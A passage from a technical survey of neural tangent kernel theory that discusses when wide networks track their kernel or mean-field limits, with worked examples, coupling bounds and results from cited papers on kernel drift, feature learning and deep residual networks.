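If the output starts at $f_0=0$, the kernel at width 100 has grown by 41 per cent when the output reaches 10, after about 8,000 units of time. At width 10,000, the same growth requires an output of 100, which takes about $10^{43}$ units. The kernel diverges at every width $m$, but in this example the time needed for 41 per cent growth increases exponentially in $\sqrt m$.

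Agreement fails sooner on harder data. Yu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 on six evenly spaced points on a circle, with alternating labels. Over 10,000 steps at learning rate 0.1, the outputs at all six points kept growing and the kernel moved visibly away from its starting values. Alternating labels probably speed this up because neighbouring inputs need large outputs of opposite sign. They also trained a four-layer network of width 500 to separate odd from even MNIST digits. Over 100,000 passes through the data, its kernel values at three selected points also drifted from where they started.

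Lee and colleagues had seen the effect in the networks' outputs. In narrow tanh networks trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the network and its linearisation separated before their outputs began to grow steadily, and the gap then became much larger. Wider networks separated from their linearisations later, so more width improves agreement over a run of fixed length. With two hidden layers of width 2,048, Lee and colleagues still found good agreement on 50,000 MNIST images under cross-entropy.

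The theorem assumes squared error, and improving its constants would not extend it to unlimited training with cross-entropy. Penalizing the distance from the initial weights restores a bound for all times, as described earlier, because the outputs then have a finite target again.

### Learning rates above the stability limit

Learning rates above $2n/\lambda_{\max}$ violate the theorem's assumptions and make the linearised network diverge, but the real network may still converge.

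The same small network shows why. With label 0 and squared error, one step of gradient descent gives exactly

$$f_{k+1}=f_k\Big(1-\eta\lambda_k+\frac{\eta^2f_k^2}m\Big),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k-\frac{\eta f_k^2}m\,(4-\eta\lambda_k).$$

While $f_k^2$ is much smaller than $m$, the kernel hardly changes. If $\eta\lambda$ lies between 2 and 4, the output changes sign and grows at each step. Once $f_k^2$ is comparable to $m$, the kernel shrinks quickly, as the second equation shows. When $\eta\lambda$ falls below 2, the output starts to shrink and training converges. Researchers call this the catapult effect. The table shows this for a network of width 1,000 that starts at $f=1$ and $\lambda=2$, with learning rate 1.5.

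| Step | Loss | Kernel | Loss of the linearised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.97 | 32 |
| 5 | 185 | 1.52 | 512 |
| 6 | 37 | 0.56 | 2,048 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 32,768 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 540 million |

The kernel falls by about 94 per cent. At learning rate 0.5, the same network converges almost at once and its kernel changes by less than 0.1 per cent.

The catapult still occurs in very wide networks. With a million neurons, nearly the same sequence occurs five steps later, with a peak loss about 1,000 times as high and the same final drop in the kernel. For any fixed number of steps, a sufficiently wide network still follows its linearisation, but in this case the linearisation diverges. The finite network reaches zero error only because its kernel changes.

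The effect is smaller in realistic networks. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on networks that learn several tasks in sequence and found that longer training and larger learning rates both made the kernel move more. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using learning rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation.

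### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty $\frac\mu2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. In a wide network, fitting the labels moves each weight by only about $1/\sqrt m$, but weight decay shrinks each weight by a fixed fraction per unit of time. After a time of order $1/\mu$, the weights have shrunk by an amount comparable to their initial size, whatever the width.

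For the small network with label 1 and squared error, gradient flow with weight decay gives

$$\dot f=\lambda(1-f)-2\mu f,\qquad \dot\lambda=\frac4m f(1-f)-2\mu\lambda .$$

The first term of the second equation is negligible at first, so the kernel decays as $e^{-2\mu t}$ even though the output fits the label. With $m=10{,}000$ and $\mu=0.001$, the kernel has dropped to 37 per cent of its initial value by time 500, while the output is about 0.997. After several thousand units of time, the network settles at

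$$f=1-\mu\sqrt m=0.9,\qquad \lambda=\frac{2f}{\sqrt m}=0.018 ,$$

with less than 1 per cent of its initial kernel. The linearised network with the same penalty keeps $\lambda=2$ and settles at about 0.9995, if it starts from zero output.

In this example, the final gap grows with width if $\mu$ stays fixed. At a million neurons, $\mu\sqrt m$ reaches 1 and the output eventually decays to zero. The penalty on the weights' distance from $\theta_0$ avoids this problem because it does not pull the weights away from the region where the linearisation is accurate.

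Lee and colleagues note that weight decay can also be applied when training a linearised network directly, but they do not measure its effect on the gap. The calculation suggests that weight decay is harmless in runs much shorter than $1/\mu$. In longer runs it violates the theorem's assumption that gradient descent minimises the squared error alone.

### Depth comparable to width

Hanin and Nica showed that the random kernel's relative fluctuations grow exponentially with the ratio of depth to width, but they left the constants open. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found them. They studied ReLU networks in the standard parametrisation, in which small initial weights replace the explicit factor $1/\sqrt m$. If depth $H$ and width $m$ grow together with $c=H/m$ fixed, the input dimension stays fixed and the weights have variance $2/m$,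 then

$$\frac{\mathbb E[K_0(x,x)^2]}{(\mathbb E[K_0(x,x)])^2}\to\frac{e^{5c}}{2c}\Big(1-\frac{1-e^{-4c}}{4c}\Big).$$

For 50 layers of width 1,000, the right-hand side is 1.20, so the kernel's standard deviation is 45 per cent of its mean. For 50 layers of width 100, the right-hand side is 6.9, so the standard deviation is 2.4 times the mean. In simulations at widths 100, 200 and 500, with 500 random initialisations of each network, the measured ratios matched the theory well.

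The kernel's behavior depends strongly on the variance of the initial weights. A variance of $2/m$, called the edge of chaos, separates two phases. In the chaotic phase, where the variance is larger, gradients grow from layer to layer. The kernel fluctuates as strongly as at the edge, and the expected relative change in $K_0(x,x)$ after one gradient step goes to infinity in the joint limit. A large output scale $\alpha$ can keep a chaotic network lazy, but $\alpha$ has to grow exponentially with depth, and the kernel is still random. In the ordered phase, where the variance is smaller, gradients shrink from layer to layer, and both the kernel's relative fluctuations and its relative change in the first step vanish.

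The kernel of a very deep network stays constant only if the initialisation is ordered. However, Seleznova (2024) explains in *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* that with this initialisation, the infinite-width kernel matrix approaches rank one as depth grows. Its smallest eigenvalues approach zero, so the network becomes almost untrainable.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, consider a milder case in which depth grows much more slowly than width, so the ratio $H/m$ goes to zero and the kernel stays deterministic. When trained fully, the limit still loses its ability to distinguish new inputs as depth increases, but they show that it gives useful predictions if depth and stopping time grow at suitable rates with the size of the dataset.

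Even an ordered initialisation does not keep the whole kernel matrix constant in practice. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks with 20 layers of width 300 on MNIST from each of the three initialisations. At the start, the kernel was largest on the diagonal and did not depend on the labels. During training, its values for pairs of images from the same class became larger than those for pairs from different classes. This result does not contradict the first-step theorem, which does not cover the Adam optimiser they used.

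Most of this change came early. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), which investigates kernel change in finite networks, describes an earlier study with the same pattern, in which the kernel evolves at first and then changes very little. Seleznova reports that, in such experiments, a kernel method using the kernel from just after the early phase performs about as well as the fully trained network. A fixed kernel can therefore describe most of training if it is taken after the early phase.

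The theorem of Lee and colleagues assumes a fixed depth, so these results don't contradict it. The failure of a deep, narrow network only shows that the theorem's constants grow quickly with depth.

### Movement in very wide hidden layers

St-Arnaud and colleagues question whether even very wide networks should be called "lazy". They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of text8, a text dataset, and measured how far the last hidden layer's outputs moved from their initial values.

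| Average over inputs | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the whole layer | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest movement of one neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |

They point out that each neuron moved little while the layer as a whole moved a lot, which is compatible with lazy training. They also prove that the inner product between two inputs' hidden-layer outputs changes during training, even as the width goes to infinity. But this inner product, a sum over $m$ neurons, is of order $m$, while its change is of order one. The kernel divides the sum by $m$, so the resulting change in the kernel goes to zero in the limit.

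In the lazy regime, tripling the width should leave the movement of the whole layer about the same and reduce the largest movement of any single neuron by a factor of roughly 1.7. Instead, the layer's movement more than doubled and the largest movement of a single neuron rose by 44 per cent. This may be because the two networks trained at different effective speeds, for example if the learning rate was not adjusted for width. Two widths are too few to establish a trend, but these measurements do not support the usual claim that individual neurons move less in wider networks.

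### When kernel movement helps

Departing from the infinite-width limit can improve a network's predictions. The initial kernel does not depend on the labels, so the target may lie mostly along directions where that kernel has small eigenvalues. A network whose kernel stays fixed then learns the target slowly and needs many examples, whereas a kernel that changes during training can strengthen the directions the task requires. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) state in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and that a changing kernel can substantially reduce the number of examples needed when the initial kernel suits the task poorly.

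Graldi and colleagues measured test error in six-layer residual networks with a base width of 64, trained on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per setting. They varied a parameter $\gamma_0$ that makes training lazy near 0 and allows strong feature learning at 1. When the networks trained on all ten classes together, test error fell as $\gamma_0$ or width increased.

The result reversed when the same networks learned the classes in several successive tasks. Average error was then lowest near $\gamma_0=0.1$, and the best $\gamma_0$ was about the same at different widths. Above that value, the networks forgot earlier tasks much more, because the features they learned for a new task replaced those the old tasks relied on. Wider networks forgot less under the lazy $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, but not under the feature-learning scaling.

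Kernel movement does not always improve performance on a single task either. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a large 2020 comparison in which infinite-width kernels often outperformed finite fully connected networks but usually did worse than finite convolutional ones. Graldi and colleagues cite work in which feature learning made fully connected networks rely on too few features and predict worse.

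These results don't contradict the tracking theorems, which bound the distance between a network and its kernel limit but not how well the limit predicts. The comparisons here report test error or forgetting, whereas the 2019 experiments measured the distance between a network's outputs and those of its linearisation. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Graldi and colleagues tested a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. According to *Beyond Scaling Curves*, it is unclear how far kernel-like behaviour influences the way state-of-the-art models improve with scale.

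## Tracking the limit when features are learned

Under mean-field scaling the kernel keeps moving however wide the network is, so a fixed kernel cannot serve as the limit. With all output weights equal to 1, the output is an average over neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle),$$

and training runs $m$ times faster to compensate. A finite network tracks its limit if these $m$ moving points stay close to a moving distribution of neurons.

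### A moving distribution of neurons

Write $\mu$ for a distribution of weight vectors and $f_\mu(x)=\mathbb E_{w\sim\mu}\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)$ for the output it produces. Under gradient flow on the whole population of examples, a neuron at position $w$ moves with velocity

$$v(w,\mu)=\mathbb E_{x,y}\big[(y-f_\mu(x))\,\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,x\big].$$

A neuron's velocity depends on its own position and, through $f_\mu$, on the average over all the others. In the limit, the distribution $\mu_t$ changes only because the neurons move, so it follows the continuity equation $\partial_t\mu_t=-\nabla\cdot(\mu_t\,v(\cdot,\mu_t))$.

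Bach and Chizat (2022), in *Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks*, prove for smooth models that the finite network's distribution of neurons converges to $\mu_t$ at each time. The loss is convex in $\mu$, though not in the weights. This helps them show that, for a ReLU network with both layers trained and initial neurons pointing in all directions, if the limiting flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. They give no convergence rate, and the estimates they knew of for the required width grew exponentially with training time.

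The limiting tangent kernel is now $\langle x,x'\rangle\,\mathbb E_{w\sim\mu_t}[\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)\sigma'(\langle w,x'\rangle)]$, which changes with $\mu_t$. Two networks with the same outputs but different neurons can therefore learn at different rates, so a proof has to compare the neurons as well as the outputs. The proof also can't rely on the contraction that a nearly fixed kernel provided in the lazy regime.

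### Propagation of chaos and the coupling argument

The neurons start as independent random draws, but training makes them dependent because each neuron's velocity depends on the output of the whole network. Each neuron contributes only $1/m$ of that output, so the dependence should be weak in a wide network. Propagation of chaos means that any fixed number of neurons, followed up to time $t$, behave increasingly like independent draws from $\mu_t$ as $m$ grows. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, study a weak form that concerns only the network's output, not the positions of its neurons.

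The standard proof compares each real neuron with an imaginary copy.

1. Start the copy $\bar w_j$ at the same weights as the real neuron $w_j$, but move it with velocity $v(\bar w_j,\mu_t)$, using the infinite-width distribution in place of the other neurons. The copies never interact, so they stay independent, and each has distribution exactly $\mu_t$.
2. Split the output gap into the difference between the real neurons and the copies, and the difference between the copies and the limit. The second part is an ordinary sampling error of order $1/\sqrt m$.
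3. Let $\delta_t$ be the root-mean-square distance between the real neurons and their copies. It starts at zero. It grows because the real neurons and the copies are in different places, and because even the copies' average output differs from $f_{\mu_t}$ by a sampling error. If the velocity is Lipschitz, with a constant $\Gamma$ that covers both its arguments, then
$$\frac{d}{dt}\delta_t\le\Gamma\,\delta_t+\frac{C}{\sqrt m}.$$
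4. Grönwall's inequality gives
$$\delta_t\le\frac{C}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{e^{\Gamma t}-1}{\Gamma}.$$

At any fixed time the gap is of order $1/\sqrt m$, as in the lazy regime, but the constant factor grows exponentially with time. With $\Gamma=C=1$, keeping $\delta_t$ below 0.1 takes about 2.2 million neurons at $t=5$ and 49 billion at $t=10$. Montanari and Urbani's guarantee lasts only until a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$ for a similar reason.

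Some exponential growth does occur, because early in training a neuron's component along a useful direction may grow like $e^{ct}$. If two neurons' components differ by 1 per cent at the start, they still differ by about 1 per cent later, but the absolute difference has grown by the same factor $e^{ct}$. A useful bound must allow for this growth without applying the worst-case rate $\Gamma$ throughout.

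### Three contributions to the gap

*Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues, 2023) does this for a specific problem. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the label is $h(\langle q,x\rangle)$, where the direction $q$ and the even, degree-four polynomial $h$ are unknown to the learner. The network averages $m$ neurons with unit-length weights and a degree-four activation, and projected gradient flow keeps the weights at unit length. Under the paper's assumptions on the coefficients, the components $s=\langle q,w\rangle$ need to be spread out across neurons, with second and fourth moments that match two values set by $h$, so the neurons should not all align with $q$.

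At the start, $s$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. In the infinite-width limit, it grows by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, over a time of order $\log d$. The loss hardly changes during this stage, then falls during a much shorter stage. A plain Grönwall bound would multiply the error by $e^{\Gamma\log d}=d^{\,\Gamma}$, which is polynomial in $d$, but the exponent is unspecified and probably large.

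Let $\hat v$ be the velocity computed from the $n$ training examples and $\hat\mu_t$ the distribution of the real neurons. For one neuron, with $\delta=w-\bar w$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\delta\|^2=A_t+B_t+C_t,$$

$$A_t=2\langle v(w,\mu_t)-v(\bar w,\mu_t),\delta\rangle,\quad B_t=2\langle v(w,\hat\mu_t)-v(w,\mu_t),\delta\rangle,\quad C_t=2\langle\hat v(w,\hat\mu_t)-v(w,\hat\mu_t),\delta\rangle .$$

The term $A_t$ comes from the limiting dynamics. It vanishes when a neuron and its copy coincide, so it amplifies an existing gap but cannot start one. The term $B_t$ comes from finite width and pushes the neuron and its copy apart at a rate of order $d/\sqrt m$. The term $C_t$ comes from finite samples and pushes them apart at a rate of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. These orders omit logarithms, a common scale factor and further terms that are small while the gap is small.

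During the long first stage, Mahankali and colleagues show that $A_t$ makes the gap grow no faster than $s$ itself, so the total amplification is about $\sqrt d$. The width error then reaches about $d^{3/2}/\sqrt m$ and the sample error about $d/\sqrt n$. Their control of $C_t$ requires the average gap to stay below $1/\sqrt d$. Solving for the two quantities gives $m>d^4$ and $n>d^3$, which agrees with the theorem: for any constant $a>3$, it is enough to have

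$$n\ge d^{\,a}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\ge d^{\,2.5+a/2},$$

apart from logarithms. With $n=d^{3.1}$ samples the width is $d^{4.05}$. The constant in the growth rate matters a great deal here. If the gap grew twice as fast as $s$, the amplification would be $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and the same calculation would require $n>d^4$.

Kernel methods also begin to work at roughly that exponent. With at most $d^4/(\ln d)^6$ samples, any kernel method whose kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs, including the infinite-width tangent kernel, fails with probability at least one half to learn most of the target's degree-four part. For large enough $d$, the finite network in the feature-learning regime therefore provably needs fewer samples than its lazy counterpart. Because of the logarithms, however, $d$ must be very large before these bounds show an advantage. At $d=100$, the lower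 bound for kernels is only about 10,000 samples, while $d^{3.1}$ is 1.6 million. Even ignoring the constants and logarithms in the network's requirement, the kernel bound exceeds $d^{3.1}$ only above about $d=500$ million.

The theorem also limits the accuracy it guarantees. Relative to the scale of the activation's coefficients, the final loss is of order $(1/\log\log d)^2$, or about 0.11 at $d=10^9$ before constants, and the theorem does not cover a smaller target at a given $d$. Discrete steps add little difficulty because training lasts only for a time of order $\log d$, so a standard error bound for Euler's method covers any learning rate below a sufficiently high inverse power of $d$.

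### A bound on the output at all times

Reaching a small loss $\varepsilon$ often takes a time that grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$, and the plain coupling bound then requires exponentially many neurons. Glasgow and Bruna avoid this by using the falling loss of the limit itself. To first order, the gap $\delta_j$ of neuron $j$ obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\delta_j=D_t(\bar w_j)\,\delta_j-\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^mQ_t(\bar w_j,\bar w_l)\,\delta_l+\text{sampling error}.$$

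The matrix $D_t$ describes how a neuron's velocity changes with its own position, and $Q_t$ describes how it changes with the positions of the others. Taken over all neurons, $Q_t$ is positive semidefinite, so the interaction can only shrink the overall gap. The amplification comes from

$$D_t(w)=\mathbb E_x\big[(f_*(x)-f_{\mu_t}(x))\,\sigma''(\langle w,x\rangle)\,xx^{\top}\big],$$

where $f_*$ is the target. This is proportional to the error that remains. If $\mathcal E_t$ is the excess risk of the limit at time $t$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the norm of $D_t$ by $C\sqrt{\mathcal E_t}$. The total amplification is therefore at most

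$$e^{CS},\qquad S=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathcal E_t}\,dt ,$$

instead of $e^{\Gamma t}$. If $\mathcal E_t=(1+t)^{-4}$, then $S=1$, and the amplification stays below $e^C$ forever. If $\mathcal E_t$ falls only like $t^{-2}$, the integral diverges logarithmically.

A finite $S$ is not quite enough, because the sampling error keeps adding to the gap, and the distance between the neurons and their copies can grow like $t/\sqrt m$. The output can stay close all the same. Along a direction in weight space where $Q_t$ has a small eigenvalue $\lambda$, the output changes by only $\sqrt\lambda$ per unit of movement. The sampling error affects the neurons through the output, so its push in that direction has the same factor:

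$$\dot X=-\lambda X+\sqrt\lambda\,\epsilon .$$

The displacement $X$ tends to $\epsilon/\sqrt\lambda$, which grows without bound as $\lambda$ shrinks, but its effect on the output, $\sqrt\lambda X$, never exceeds $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\lambda=10^{-6}$, the weights drift by up to 10 and the output by at most 0.01. The theorem therefore concerns weak propagation of chaos, bounding the mean squared output gap over inputs. A bound on the neurons' positions that holds for all time may not exist.

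The first-order equation also omits terms that grow with the neurons' drift. Glasgow and Bruna can control these terms until a time $t_*$ of order $m^{1/6}$, which is about 10 for a million neurons, ignoring constants. After $t_*$, they bound the gap using the loss instead of tracking the neurons. The finite network's loss never rises under gradient flow on the population loss, and the limit's loss $\mathcal E_{t_*}$ is already small, so both functions stay near $f_*$ and each other. In root mean square over inputs, the gap at any later time is at most the gap at $t_*$ plus $2\sqrt{\mathcal E_{t_*}}$.

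If the limiting excess risk falls like $t^{-p}$ with $p>2$, the squared output gap is at most of order

$$\Big(\frac dm\Big)^{\min(p,6)/6}$$

at all times, apart from logarithms and a constant that depends on $C$, $p$ and the length of any slow initial stage.

| Excess risk of the limit | Root-mean-square output gap | Extra width needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-6}$ or faster | $m^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
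| $t^{-4}$ | $m^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| $t^{-3}$ | $m^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| barely faster than $t^{-2}$ | close to $m^{-1/6}$ | about 64 times |

The same argument covers finite samples and discrete steps, which add terms of order $(d/n)^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt\eta$ to the squared gap. Halving the sample part of the root-mean-square gap therefore takes 256 times as many examples. Because all these dependences are polynomial, gradient descent reaches loss $\varepsilon$ with a number of neurons, samples and steps polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ if the limiting loss falls faster than $t^{-2}$, possibly after an initial stage whose length is of order $\log d$.

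### What the rate condition excludes

The condition requires the limit's excess risk to reach zero, so some distribution of neurons must represent the target exactly. It also excludes targets that the limit learns too slowly. At a rate of exactly $t^{-2}$, a weaker bound holds, in which the power of $m$ depends on the constant $C$. There is no result for slower rates, and Glasgow and Bruna point out that the loss falls more slowly than this in many practical tasks. The bound is also too weak to be useful for problems with a long initial plateau. A plateau of length $\log d$ introduces a factor polynomial in $d$, but if the length is a power of $d$, the factor is exponential.

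In simulations, Glasgow and Bruna estimated $S$ from ReLU networks of width 32,768, trained until time 512 on targets with four degrees of smoothness. In 128 dimensions, the integral appeared to converge for all four. In two dimensions, it did not converge for the least smooth target. For that case, an earlier local analysis by Chizat, Colombo and colleagues predicts a rate of exactly $t^{-2}$. The theorem requires a smooth activation, which ReLU is not, so the simulations test the rate condition but not the bound.

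The theorem also keeps the output weights fixed. Glasgow and Bruna expect it to extend to trained output weights, but this seems doubtful with noisy labels and a fixed load, since the networks that Montanari and Urbani study overfit by growing those weights.

### Bounds that use noise or convexity

Most earlier bounds that hold at all times are for mean-field Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to the movement of every neuron. The noise spreads the neurons out and pulls any two distributions towards the same stationary one, so errors shrink exponentially. Several of these bounds are of order $1/m$. However, according to Mahankali and colleagues, the noise must be weak to reach a low loss, with an inverse temperature at least proportional to $d$. Errors can then shrink at a rate as small as $e^{-d}$, so training can take time exponential in $d$.

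Other results assume that the loss is strongly convex near its minimum, so that every small displacement of the neurons raises the loss. This can hold when the best network uses a few isolated neuron positions, but it fails when the optimal neurons fill a continuous region, because $Q_t$ then has eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero. Glasgow and Bruna's result requires neither noise nor an assumption about the landscape near the optimum.

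The closest earlier result, by Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues in 2020, also relies on the loss decaying, at a rate of $t^{-4}$, but it takes width to infinity before time. The second-order terms disappear when the limits are taken in that order, so the result gives no bound for a network of a given width.

### Fluctuations around the limiting path

In *Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem*, Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2024) find the exact order and limiting distribution of the deviations, rather than just an upper bound, for stochastic gradient descent over a fixed period. They train two-layer networks with a smooth, bounded activation on fresh random batches. They omit the compensating factor $m$ from the learning rate, so each step moves a neuron by about $1/m$ and $m$ steps make up one unit of time.

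Their law of large numbers states that the whole path of the neurons' distribution converges in probability to the deterministic path $\mu_t$. Their central limit theorem states that the difference, multiplied by $\sqrt m$, converges to a random process that solves a linear equation driven by Gaussian noise. The random initial weights determine the process's starting value, and the batches produce the noise. Both contribute to the difference at order $1/\sqrt m$. For the batches, this is because each one shifts the distribution by a random amount of about $1/m$, and $m$ independent shifts per unit of time add up to about $\sqrt m\cdot1/m=1/\sqrt m$.

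The covariance of the driving process is inversely proportional to the batch size, so larger batches reduce this noise. Descours and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of width 800 and measured how much the average length of a neuron's weight vector varied across networks. The variance fell as the batch size rose from 1 to 20. Networks of width 10,000 trained on handwritten digits showed the same trend, although the theorem does not cover their ReLU activation or cross-entropy loss.

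The theorems also allow extra Gaussian noise of standard deviation $m^{-\beta}$ in every step. Over time $t$, this noise adds variance $t\,m^{1-2\beta}$ to each weight, which vanishes as $m$ grows if $\beta>1/2$, the condition in the law of large numbers. The central limit theorem describes deviations multiplied by $\sqrt m$, so the added variance becomes $t\,m^{3/2-2\beta}$ and vanishes only if $\beta>3/4$. At $\beta=3/4$, the scaled deviation of the average squared weight gains a term that grows linearly with time, and simulations with 20,000 neurons agree with this prediction.

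Other sources of randomness can change the limit itself. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) analyses dropout, which switches off a random set of neurons at each step. Dropout is known to act as a penalty on the loss, but this effect remains at infinite width only if the learning rate is at most of order $1/m$. With a fixed learning rate, the limit evolves in discrete steps and contains no such penalty. The infinite-width path therefore depends on how the learning rate, dropout rate and width scale together.

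### Depth as a source of width

A deep residual network contains many more neurons than one layer does, and all of them can help it track a limit. Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, studies networks with $H$ blocks of $m$ units each, in which block $\ell$ updates a $d$-dimensional signal $h$ by

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\frac{\alpha}{Hm}\sum_{j=1}^m\phi(h_{\ell-1},z_{j,\ell}).$$

Here $z_{j,\ell}$ are the weights of one unit, and $\alpha$ scales the contribution of each block instead of the final output. As $H$ grows, the signal follows a differential equation in which an average over a distribution of units replaces the sum. For $\alpha=1$ and smooth units, the gap after $k$ steps of gradient descent is, with high probability, at most of order

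$$\frac1H+\frac1{\sqrt{Hm}} .$$

The first term is the error from replacing a differential equation with $H$ discrete blocks. The second is a sampling error that depends on depth times width rather than width alone. Each block adds only a small random error, and these errors average out across blocks as well as within them. A very deep network can therefore approach the infinite-width limit even with one unit per block. With 10,000 units in total, the two terms add up to 0.02 for 100 blocks of 100 units and to 0.0101 for 10,000 blocks of one unit, ignoring constant factors.

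Chizat pairs each of the $Hm$ units with a copy that follows the limiting dynamics, then jointly bounds the errors in the weights and in the forward and backward signals, one training step at a time. Each step adds a new approximation error and amplifies the old ones. The constants depend on the total training time $\eta k$, so the bound is not uniform in time.

A larger $\alpha$ makes each block lazy. Its units move by only about $1/\alpha$, and the block becomes nearly linear in its weights, provided that its average contribution at the start is zero. The distance to this linearised limit is at most of order

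$$\frac1\alpha+\frac1H+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Hm}} .$$

The first term is the linearisation error, and the last grows with $\alpha$ because the scale also magnifies the randomness of the initial weights. The bound vanishes only if $\alpha$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{Hm}$. Its two $\alpha$-dependent terms are equal at $\alpha=(Hm)^{1/4}$. For 10,000 units, each is 0.1 at $\alpha=10$, compared with a sampling error of 0.01 at $\alpha=1$. These bounds suggest that a deep residual network tracks its feature-learning limit more closely than its lazy limit.

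The gap also depends on the signal's dimension $d$. When each block is a two-layer network with $m$ at least of order $d$, Chizat shows that features keep changing within each block if the blocks are scaled by $\sqrt d/(Hm)$. With gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, the gap is then of order $1/H+\sqrt{d/(Hm)}$. In many practical architectures $m$ is comparable to $d$, so the second term, the sampling error, is of order $1/\sqrt H$ and shrinks with depth even when $m/d$ stays fixed.

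To test the rates, Chizat trained tanh networks of various depths $H$ and widths $m$ on ten random examples in ten dimensions and compared them with a reference network of 1,000 blocks of 1,000 units each. After 100 steps, when training had nearly converged, the measured gaps closely followed $0.15/H+0.22/\sqrt{Hm}$, with the two coefficients fitted by hand. At depth 100 and width 1, the formula gives a gap of about 0.024.
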